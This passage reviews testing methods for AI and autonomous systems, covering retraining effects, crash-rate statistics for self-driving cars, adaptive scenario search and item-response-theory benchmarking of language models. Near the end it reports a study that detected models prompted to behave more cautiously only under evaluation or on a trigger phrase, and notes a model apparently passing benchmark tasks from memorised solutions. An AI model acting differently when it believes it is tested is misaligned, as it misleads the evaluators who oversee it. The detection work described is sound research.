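The Stryker's design hardly changed between its two test phases, but an AI model may change every few weeks, and each retraining can alter its behaviour on any input. Old results can still be useful, because a retrained detector usually keeps the same architecture and most of the same training data, so it will often succeed and fail on the same cases as the previous version. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) treats results from similar earlier vehicles as the lowest level of fidelity,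 below simulation. Testers can treat a model's old results the same way if they measure how well those results predict the new version's performance.

With recorded video, testers can run the new version on the whole fixed test set and compare it with the old one case by case, so they don't need to guess how much the old scores should count. Live trials are expensive to repeat, but testers could repeat a random sample of them with the new version and use the old results to make the estimate of its performance more precise. Badithela and colleagues used simulation results in a similar way.

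How much this saves depends on how many individual results change. Suppose the old version succeeds in 90% of cases and the new one in 93%. If 1% of cases go from success to failure and 4% go the other way, the correlation between old and new results is about 0.69. With plenty of old trials, the tester could run up to 48% fewer new ones. If 4% go from success to failure and 7% go the other way, the success rate still improves by 3 points, but the saving is at most 9%. If 6.3% go from success to failure, the two versions' results are unrelated and the old trials don't reduce the number of new ones needed.

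A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips in updates to open language models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems and each update had 10 to 17 negative flips, so every new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old one had solved. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the figure was at least 6%.

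Testers can't easily predict where the flips will occur. Sheng and Lu found that the old version's low confidence only partly explained them, and less so on harder tasks. They also compared other warning signs, such as how much the two versions' output probabilities differed, and none worked best for every task and update. Retesting only the cases where the old version had low confidence would therefore miss some of the new failures.

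These figures may overstate the problem for a routine retraining. The study compared public releases spanning about two years, and a release can change much more than a detector retrained with a few hundred extra images. It also used one answer per question, so a small change that reverses a borderline answer counts as a flip. Developers can also reduce negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that did so by training the new model to imitate the old one or by combining several models.

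A new version with few flips on a fixed test set may still fail in conditions that the set doesn't contain. For example, a detector retrained with snow images might get worse in deserts. Developers may also overfit to the fixed set, so testers still need the independent dataset that the Pentagon requires. Corrections for simulator bias can also go out of date. If the old detector did 20 points better in simulation than in the field, a new one trained partly on simulated images might do 30 points better.

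A hierarchical model could treat versions of a system as Dickinson and colleagues treated Stryker variants, and estimate how much versions usually differ. But that study had data on eight variants, and after the first retraining a tester has only two versions. With so few, the prior largely determines how much the old results count. A record of more versions would help with routine updates but would be a poor guide to a version with a new architecture. Seif and colleagues list evolving AI models as future work for the Purdue method, so its reported savings apply only to a detector that stays the same throughout the test.

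## Searching for failures of self-driving vehicles

A developer can test a self-driving car by driving it on public roads and counting the crashes. This avoids errors from an unrealistic simulator, but serious crashes are so rare that the test requires a very large number of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles are needed.

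*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, gives the human benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving car causes deaths independently at a rate of λ per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−λn). For 95% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers, *n* has to be so large that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

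e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20/λ = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to complete a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. If the developer plans to tolerate one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Even a good car would often fail the zero-death test. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

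The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent and crashes are the better unit. The correction makes little difference, because it raises the requirement only to 291 million miles.

Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the car's, a normal approximation gives

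n = 1.645² × λ/(λ₀ − λ)²

A car that is 20% safer would need a test of about 5 billion miles, and would still have only an even chance of passing. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes the same figure from RAND and warns that the normal distribution is inaccurate when crashes are few. After a test with no deaths, for example, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, however short the test was. The approximation causes little error at 5 billion miles, because a fleet of such cars would have about 44 deaths over that distance.

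These figures apply only if the car stays the same. According to a University of York page on testing automated driving, developers would have to start again whenever they change the car's functions or its environment.

### What road mileage can show

Milder outcomes are more frequent, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Americans had about 77 road injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the same calculation a car would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher. According to the York page, which uses German crash statistics, a car would have to drive 11.6 million km without a collision to show that it averages at least 3.85 million km between collisions.

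In 2016, no developer of self-driving vehicles had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. With 100 million miles, a developer could learn a lot about injuries but little about deaths. A fleet with the human injury rate would have about 77 injuries over that distance. If the fleet had only 38, the upper 95% confidence limit would be about 50, well below 77. At the human death rate, a fleet would average 1.1 deaths over the same distance and have a 34% chance of recording none.

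The human rate also has to come from similar driving. A national average mixes city streets with motorways and dry days with snow, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis that work only in a few warm cities.

### Planning a test from disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a car leaves automated mode because its technology failed or the test driver had to take over. California requires companies that test automated cars there to report these events every year. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses reports from December 2017 to November 2019, mainly from Waymo, to plan acceptance tests.

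Their simplest model assumes a constant rate of *m* disengagements per car per day. The company tests for a total number of vehicle-days (ten cars for 100 days make 1,000) and passes if it has no more than *c* disengagements. The plan has to balance two risks against the length of the test:

- The consumer's risk is the probability that *m* is 0.016 or more, given that the car passed.
- The producer's risk is the probability that *m* is 0.013 or less, given that the car failed.

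At the assumed 210 miles a day, these limits correspond to one disengagement every 13,100 miles and one every 16,200 miles. Zheng and colleagues capped the consumer's risk at 8.6% and discarded any plan that another plan matched or beat on every other criterion. Three of the remaining plans follow.

| Vehicle-days | Disengagements allowed | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
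| 687 | 10 | 8.6% | 18.2% | 64% |
| 965 | 15 | 8.6% | 13.8% | 71% |
| 1,302 | 21 | 8.6% | 9.9% | 76% |

The longest of these takes about 273,000 miles, a thousandth of RAND's figure. It is shorter partly because disengagements are far more common than deaths, but also because the plan depends heavily on the earlier reports. A car with a disengagement rate of exactly 0.016 would pass the 1,302-day test 57% of the time. The consumer's risk is still only 8.6% because the 2017–2019 data make such a high rate unlikely before the test begins. A fixed-length test that ignored those data and limited both error risks to 10% would take about 10,600 vehicle-days. A buyer who doubts that the old record applies to the current software should ask for a test closer to that length.

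A second model lets the disengagement rate change over time as developers improve the system. One plan tests five cars for 157 days each and allows 11 disengagements, with a consumer's risk of 12.6% and a producer's risk of 14.4%. Zheng and colleagues still take the trend from the earlier reports, so the model does not account for an update that suddenly makes the car worse.

Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed California's reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated an average of 86% of disengagements, in some cases only out of caution, and testers gave distinct descriptions in 4% of reports. A company whose approval depended on this count could lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the test more dangerous.

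### Searching for the boundary between success and failure

Testers can produce failures in a simulator without hurting anyone, and they can use earlier results to choose the next scenario. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a tool that chooses scenarios this way for US military test ranges. They tried it on underwater vehicles, but testers could also use it for cars, because it needs only a list of conditions to vary and a score for each run.

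The tool looks for performance boundaries, which Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, define as places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. For example, moving an obstacle slightly might make a vehicle take a longer route and run out of battery. The search works as follows:

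1. The tester lists the conditions to vary, such as obstacle positions and start time, and the simulator runs a first batch of scenarios.
2. The software fits a surrogate model, such as a Gaussian process, to the results.
3. It scores many candidate scenarios and runs those with the highest scores.
4. It adds the results, refits the surrogate and repeats until the budget runs out.
5. It clusters runs with the same kind of outcome and pairs each run with its nearest neighbour from a different cluster. The closest pairs mark the boundaries.

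The score in the third step is

|∇μ(x)|ᵍ × σ(x)ᵛ

where ∇μ(x) is the slope of the surrogate's prediction at scenario *x*, σ(x) is its uncertainty there, and *g* and *v* set the balance between them. Suppose both exponents are 1. A scenario with a slope of 8 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 8, while one with a slope of 2 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 10, so the software runs the second one first. Without the uncertainty term, the search would keep returning to the first boundary it found.

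Fitting a Gaussian process to many runs is slow, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) therefore also uses a simpler score, which multiplies the variance of the outcomes at a candidate's nearest tested neighbours by their average distance from the candidate. Mullins compared both searches with a Sobol sequence, a space-filling design, on artificial functions with known boundaries. The table shows how many runs each method took to cover 90% of the boundaries.

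| Test function | Sobol sequence | Gaussian process search | Nearest-neighbour search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two inputs, continuous score | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Two inputs, five distinct outcomes | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Three inputs, five distinct outcomes | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The adaptive searches helped most where the boundaries were sharp. Adding a third input made every method require much more testing. Inputs that have no effect on the outcome also hinder the search, because they make similar scenarios look far apart. With up to ten such inputs, the nearest-neighbour search was barely better than the Sobol sequence. Mullins largely solved this by estimating how much each input matters and shrinking the scale of those that matter little.

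The largest experiment simulated an underwater vehicle that had to visit several areas, surface to transmit data at the right time and return home. The scenarios varied in 18 ways, and each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it stayed safe. Mullins submitted a million runs for each method and obtained about 850,000 valid ones with the Sobol sequence and 883,000 with the adaptive search. The adaptive search found more examples of the rare outcomes, and its runs were on average about 10% closer to a boundary between outcomes.

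That is a modest gain for so many runs. Three levels of 18 factors make 387 million combinations, so even 883,000 runs can cover only a small fraction of them. Mullins had also made the vehicle's decision-making poor to get a good mix of outcomes. For a car that crashes once in a million drives, the first batch would probably contain no crashes, and a surrogate fitted to pass/fail results would be flat. Testers would need a continuous score, such as the smallest gap between the car and any other vehicle, to guide the search.

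Scattered failures are harder to find this way. When Mullins added random wrong outcomes throughout the artificial function's range, the search treated them as signs of a boundary and used runs near them. Its advantage shrank steeply as the share of wrong outcomes rose from 0 to 10%, though it still did better than the Sobol sequence. The Pentagon's developmental testers worry that machine-learning systems fail in this scattered way.

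### From a list of failures to a failure rate

A boundary search deliberately looks for failures, so the share of its runs that fail does not indicate the failure rate in use. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* uses reinforcement learning to find likely failures in simulation and assesses the risk separately, with other methods.

Importance sampling can do both, provided that the tester draws scenarios at random with known probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario *x* in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is

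(1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where C(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed in test *i* and 0 otherwise. A scenario that is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road counts for a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as every scenario that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. The boundary search does not meet the requirement of known probabilities, because it picks the highest-scoring candidates. Its surrogate could predict the outcomes of ordinary drives, but any error in the surrogate would then carry over to the estimated rate.

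Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 1% of these cases. If it never crashes otherwise, its crash rate is one per million drives. A tester who simulates ordinary traffic would need 50 million drives to see about 50 crashes. If the tester instead includes a dangerous cut-in on half of all drives, 10,000 drives produce about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one per million. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate.

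Suppose the car also meets a stopped lorry on one drive in 2,000 and crashes in 1% of those encounters. The true crash rate is then six per million drives. If the test never includes a stopped lorry, the tester will still report one per million with a standard error of 14%, and nothing in the results will show that this is a sixth of the true rate.

Including the lorry on very few test drives meets the formal condition but hardly helps. If it appears on one test drive in 10,000, a crash with it has a weight of 5. A test of 10,000 drives has a 99% chance of containing no such crash, in which case the estimate is again about one per million. In the other 1% of tests, a single lorry crash raises the estimate to about 500 per million. The average over many tests is the correct six per million, but a tester who runs only one test will almost certainly get an estimate that is precise but wrong.

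### Traffic trained to test the car

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the test distribution. The surrounding cars in their simulator normally follow models based on large datasets of real driving in Michigan. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that one of them will make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Because the software has both this probability and the natural one, it can weight any resulting crash correctly.

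The network is trained to make the estimated crash rate as precise as possible. It receives a reward of zero after a drive without a crash. After a crash, it receives a penalty equal to the crash's weight under the current network multiplied by its weight under the policy that generated the drive. Reducing the average penalty reduces the variance of the estimate.

Nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. The team therefore removed moments when no manoeuvre was likely to affect the chance of a crash and joined up the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

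In one version, the network learned from drives it had influenced. The weighted estimate came out too low, even though the crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress. If the network never selected a manoeuvre that could cause a crash, it never learned that the crash was possible. It could also reduce its penalties by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data under a fixed policy, with a 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments.

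They then counted the drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
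| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In ordinary traffic, the simulated car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million drives. This level of precision takes about (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. In the trained traffic, the car crashed about 3.2 times per thousand drives, so 91,000 drives produce about 290 crashes. The estimate needs more crashes than in ordinary traffic because the crashes have unequal weights. Without weights, the tester would overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000.

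To check for bias, the team ran 234 million ordinary drives on the two-lane highway and compared them with about 3 million in trained traffic. The weighted rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. The drive counts in the table don't include training, but testers can reuse the trained traffic for several systems. The same traffic gave an accurate estimate for a second simulated car without retraining, again about 1,000 times faster.

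In the track trials, a real Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual cars. The team calculated the figure of 25 million laps in ordinary traffic rather than driving them. They used simplified traffic models on the tracks because the full ones would have required about 10,000 laps. The speed-up of more than 100,000 times therefore applies to the simplified traffic and can't be compared directly with the simulation results. Because the estimate comes from only 156 laps, it also depends heavily on whether the trained traffic includes every important way to crash.

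### Whether simulated failures are real

A search can find failures that exist only in the simulator. If testers use the results to choose field tests, a false failure wastes one of those tests. Simulator errors matter more when testers want to estimate a crash rate, because weighting the results corrects only for how often the test includes each scenario. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, the estimated crash rate will be too low no matter how many runs they do. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because, on average, the estimates match the results of ordinary driving in the same simulator.

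In November 2017, Mullins tested boundaries found in simulation with a small underwater vehicle at a US Navy test site in Keyport, Washington. The team selected five pairs of scenarios from 120,000 simulated ones, and in each pair a small change led to different behaviour. It had time for at most 24 runs. The team had measured the vehicle's drag, speed and battery use to make the simulator accurate, but the tidal data had almost no relation to the actual currents, and the vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation.

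Two pairs behaved as predicted, although bad weather limited one to a single run of each scenario. In a third, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as expected but then took a different route. In the other two pairs, the boundary had shifted so far that both scenarios fell on the same side. The team had run extra simulations around each pair beforehand and prepared versions that were further apart, with changes to the starting battery level or the time allowed for transmission. In these versions, the vehicle showed both behaviours. Mullins concluded that the tests had confirmed all five boundaries.

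This is good evidence that the simulator found real kinds of behaviour, but weaker evidence that it put the boundaries in the right places. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often a simulated failure is false, especially since the team chose them from a large set. Testers could get a better estimate by drawing simulated failures at random and repeating them in the field. They would also have to repeat some simulated successes, because a search in a simulator will miss any failure the simulator cannot produce.

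The track trials by Feng and colleagues could not reveal some kinds of failure. The Lincoln they tested received other cars' positions by radio, so its software didn't have to detect them, and it found its own position with high-precision satellite positioning. The US Department of Transportation sorts the causes of disengagements into localization, perception, prediction, planning, control and system faults. The trials could expose poor planning or control, but not a camera that misses a car in low sun. They also varied only traffic and road layout. Adding weather would require new data on how often each kind of weather occurs and how it affects the sensors and other drivers.

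## Choosing benchmark questions adaptively for language models

Developers usually test a language model on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with an answer key, and report the share it gets right. Large benchmarks take a lot of computing time. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that running one model through HELM, a well-known collection, can take over 4,000 hours on graphics processors. Many questions also provide little information about a given model because they are far too easy or too hard for it.

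The search for performance boundaries in underwater vehicles concentrated on scenarios near the line between success and failure. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for choosing benchmark questions, called Fluid Benchmarking. It estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the next question to suit that estimate.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

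The method relies on item response theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing. The theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. In the two-parameter logistic version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. As ability moves from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above, the chance rises from 27% to 73% if *a* is 2, but only from 44% to 56% if *a* is 0.5.

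Ability has no natural unit, so testers often set the scale so that a reference group of models has an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They estimate *a* and *b* from the recorded answers of many earlier models, a step called calibration, and then treat those values as fixed when they test a new model.

Fisher information measures how much a question should sharpen the ability estimate:

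I = a²P(1 − P)

A question's information about a model's ability is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. It then equals a²/4, where a is the question's discrimination. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 therefore takes about 11 well-matched questions with a discrimination of 2, or about 44 with a discrimination of 1.

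### One round of an adaptive test

Suppose a model's answers so far put its ability at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5, and three questions remain.

| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 27% | 0.79 |
| C | 2.5 | −1.0 | 99% | 0.04 |

The software asks question B. Question A matches the model's ability better, but B discriminates twice as well, and information depends on the square of discrimination. A correct answer raises the ability estimate to 1.30, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.89, a smaller change because a wrong answer was more likely. Either answer reduces the standard error to about 0.45. The software then recalculates the information for the remaining questions and repeats the process until it has asked the planned number. For a weaker model with an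 ability of −1, it would have chosen C, which has an information of 1.56 at that level.

### How well Fluid Benchmarking worked

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on language models during pretraining, the first stage, when a model trains on general text. They used 61 to 94 copies saved while training each of six open models, which had 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered science, general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. The researchers calibrated each benchmark's questions separately on 102 other models.

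They measured validity by the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests similar abilities. They measured noise by adding up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a model's score during training and dividing the sum by the net change from start to finish. A score that rises steadily gets a noise value of about 1. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Method | Difference in rank with 10, 100 and 500 questions | Noise with 10, 100 and 500 questions |
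| --- | --- | --- |
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 20.0, 16.9, 9.1 | 29.0, 19.8, 10.2 |
| Random questions, scored by ability | 14.1, 10.6, 8.4 | 18.2, 17.8, 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1, 8.7, 8.3 | 10.7, 6.1, 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions did nearly as well as 500 randomly chosen ones scored by accuracy. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, Fluid Benchmarking beat random sampling on both measures using one-fiftieth as many questions.

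The middle row separates the two parts of the method. With 100 questions, scoring by ability accounts for 6.3 of the 8.2-point improvement in rank, and adaptive choice accounts for the rest. A tester could therefore get most of the gain in validity by giving every model the same random questions and scoring by ability. Adaptive choice accounts for most of the reduction in noise.

The size of that reduction is uncertain. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a noise value of 23.8, compared with 10.2 for 500 random questions, although asking more questions should reduce noise. The measure divides by the net change in score, so a model whose score ends training close to where it started can produce a huge value. A few such cases probably dominate the averages. With 100 random questions scored by accuracy, for example, the average was 49.7 on MMLU and 3.8 on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark.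 It is more certain that Fluid Benchmarking reduces noise, because with 100 questions it had the least noise on every benchmark and for every model.

### Fixed subsets and later adaptive tests

Maia Polo and colleagues had earlier used item response theory to choose a fixed subset. They sorted MMLU's questions into 100 groups that seemed to need similar abilities, kept one question from each and weighted it by the size of its group. They then combined the weighted score with the score that the fitted model predicts for the whole benchmark:

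estimate = λ × weighted score + (1 − λ) × predicted score

Here λ is B²/(B² + v), where B is the typical bias of the prediction and v is the variance of the weighted score. If the weighted score is 70% with a standard error of 3 points, and the prediction is 66% with a typical bias of 2 points, λ is 0.31 and the estimate is 67.2%.

The 100 questions in tinyBenchmarks predicted full MMLU scores with an average error of about 2 points. For a model that scores 65%, 100 random questions would be off by about 4 points on average. A fixed subset also lets testers ask all the questions at once and give every model the same ones. When Hofmann and colleagues compared tinyBenchmarks with adaptive selection at about 100 questions, tinyBenchmarks was almost as good at ranking models (9.8 against 8.7, where lower is better) but much noisier (30.5 against 6.1). Fixed subsets look adequate for comparing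 finished models, but less so for tracking small changes during training.

Later adaptive methods reportedly need far fewer questions, but the reduction depends on what they are compared with. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, introduced ATLAS, which adds a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly. They calibrated it on more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once the ability estimate was precise enough. ATLAS needed up to 90% fewer questions than the full benchmarks. Compared with a random sample of 100 questions, the reduction is closer to two-thirds.

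| Benchmark | Questions asked by ATLAS | Average error in predicted accuracy, ATLAS | Average error, 100 random questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | 32 | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 30 | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |

Calibration is itself laborious, because many models have to answer each new question before testers know its difficulty. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used 22 datasets and 172 models to train a single predictor that estimates a question's difficulty from its text. This method, called amortised calibration, replaces the separate calibration of each question, and it fitted the data about as well as ordinary calibration.

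Truong and colleagues also found that adaptive testing needed an average of 53% fewer questions than random testing, and up to 86% fewer. However, the test-takers in that experiment were simulated, with abilities drawn from a normal distribution, and real models may not follow the formula as closely as simulated ones do.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. For several of these, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover a model's score on the full benchmark.

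### Uneven skills

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in chemistry and 0 in law, and a test with equal numbers of questions from both subjects estimates its ability as 1. For a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, the formula predicts a 50% chance of success. The real chance is 73% in chemistry and 27% in law.

Hofmann and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they tried one scale for all six benchmarks. The model Amber-6.7B became less truthful during pretraining, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. But its estimated ability on that benchmark rose, because the fit gave more weight to questions that followed the general trend. The researchers therefore used a separate scale for each benchmark.

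Safety benchmarks fit a single scale particularly badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. A single safety score would hide the fact that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between the two kinds of benchmark).

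### Newer models and unreliable calibration

A question's fitted difficulty depends on how earlier models performed on it. If none of those models could answer a certain group of questions, calibration gives them all the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a stronger new model will quickly reach that group, where the fitted difficulties don't distinguish harder questions from easier ones.

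To measure the effect of time, Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a science benchmark, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used it to test 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when models were split at random, and the error in predicted accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2. The loss is modest, but a larger jump in capability could increase it. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and note that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from old ones.

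Calibration can also go wrong even when the models don't change. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks have many more questions and far fewer models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of imbalance. With so few models, some questions seem by luck to separate strong models from weak ones well, and an adaptive test will favour those questions.

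Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by calibrating the questions separately on two halves of their models. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 most discriminating questions in the first half kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the second. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so if a question keeps 28% of its discrimination, its maximum information is about 8% of the first estimate. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme values raised the share of discrimination kept to 68%. Without such a correction, the standard error will be too small and an adaptive test will stop too early.

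### Faulty questions

One wrong answer key in a benchmark of 5,000 questions changes a score by 0.02 percentage points. In the worked round above, a wrong key for question B would mark a correct answer wrong and lower the ability estimate from 1.30 to 0.89, almost one standard error.

Adaptive selection offers some protection against mislabelled questions. When a question's answer key is wrong, strong models do no better on it than weak ones, so it gets a low discrimination and the software rarely picks it. In MMLU tests of 100 questions, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 known labelling errors with random selection and 0.01 with Fluid Benchmarking.

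This protection fails if the calibration models were too weak to know the right answer, because a question with a wrong key then looks like a hard one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for such questions. They fitted each question twice, first assuming that a very strong model would always match the key and then that it never would. A better fit under the second assumption suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% were mislabelled. AI models supplied the labels for this check, so the figure is less certain than one based on expert review.

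The risk is greatest among the hardest questions, which an adaptive test gives to the strongest models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each with software tests that decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

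- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

If a test of a strong model drew 30 tasks from this hard group, about 18 would be faulty. A random 30 from the whole benchmark would include about five faulty ones, assuming the unaudited tasks are sound.

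Low discrimination might not keep these tasks out, because some models had been exposed to the solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out. If newer models pass such tasks from memory and older ones fail, calibration will assign them high discrimination, and the adaptive test will tend to select questions that measure exposure to the answers.

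Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken too. Some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. Testers who plan to ask only a few dozen questions should check each one by hand, which takes much less work than checking thousands.

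### Comparing models that answered different questions

Two models that take an adaptive test may get few of the same questions. In ATLAS, the overlap between tests was 11% to 23%. The models' raw percentages are not comparable, because the stronger model got harder questions. The comparison therefore depends on the fitted difficulties. If the difficulties of one model's questions are all 0.2 too high, its ability estimate will be 0.2 too high, and adding more questions with the same error won't correct it. Among 3,000 models with normally distributed abilities, an error of 0.2 near the middle shifts a model's rank by almost 240 places. Testers can check for such errors by also giving every model a common set of questions.

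A shared scale is still useful for following a system as it changes. Truong and colleagues scored four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The ability scores were 0.79 for the March 2023 version, 0.99 for June 2023, 0.02 for November 2023 and −0.63 for January 2024, so they fell in two successive updates after June. Truong and colleagues conclude that safety rose and then fell, but they date the last version to January 2023, a year before OpenAI released it.

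### Finding weaknesses instead of ranking models

A precise ability score helps a developer choose between models, but it does not show where the chosen model fails. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a test of 50 questions leaves out at least seven. Selecting questions by Fisher information ignores subject coverage, so the selected questions may come from only a few subjects. Li and colleagues recommend adding rules to balance the test's content.

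Adaptive tests also avoid questions that look easy for the model. Question C had an information of only 0.04 because the model had a 99% chance of answering it correctly, yet a failure on C would alarm a user more than a failure on B. Person-fit statistics are used to detect such unexpected results. Suppose a model has a 95% chance on each of two easy questions and a 10% chance on each of two hard ones. It has a 73% chance of getting only the easy ones right and a 0.0025% chance of getting only the hard ones right, although the score is the same.

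Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this idea to detect models that change their behaviour during a test. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, but only for one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. Person-fit statistics detected at least 80% of these cases with a false alarm rate of 10%. If one model in twenty behaved this way, about 30% of the flagged models would be real cases. The check used 196 questions, and a ten-question adaptive test would probably contain too few easy questions for it to work.

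Land and Bikel came closer to locating weaknesses by estimating a separate ability for each model on each part of a benchmark. Reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training, did better than their own average at judging preferences and worse at mathematics. Land and Bikel used complete sets of answers rather than adaptive tests. Ling and colleagues describe adaptive methods that direct more questions to uncertain groups or rare failures, then correct the overall score with weights, as in active testing. But Hofmann and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, judged their methods by how well they reproduced scores and rankings, not by how many weaknesses they found.

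A tester could run a short adaptive test in every subject. At 11 well-matched questions each, MMLU's 57 subjects would take 627 questions, less than 5% of the benchmark, provided that each subject has enough questions with a discrimination of 2. The results would show how performance varies by subject, but not how it varies with conditions that the benchmark holds constant, such as the wording of the prompt or the tools available to the model. Testers have to vary those as separate factors.

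## Factorial experiments on language-model agents

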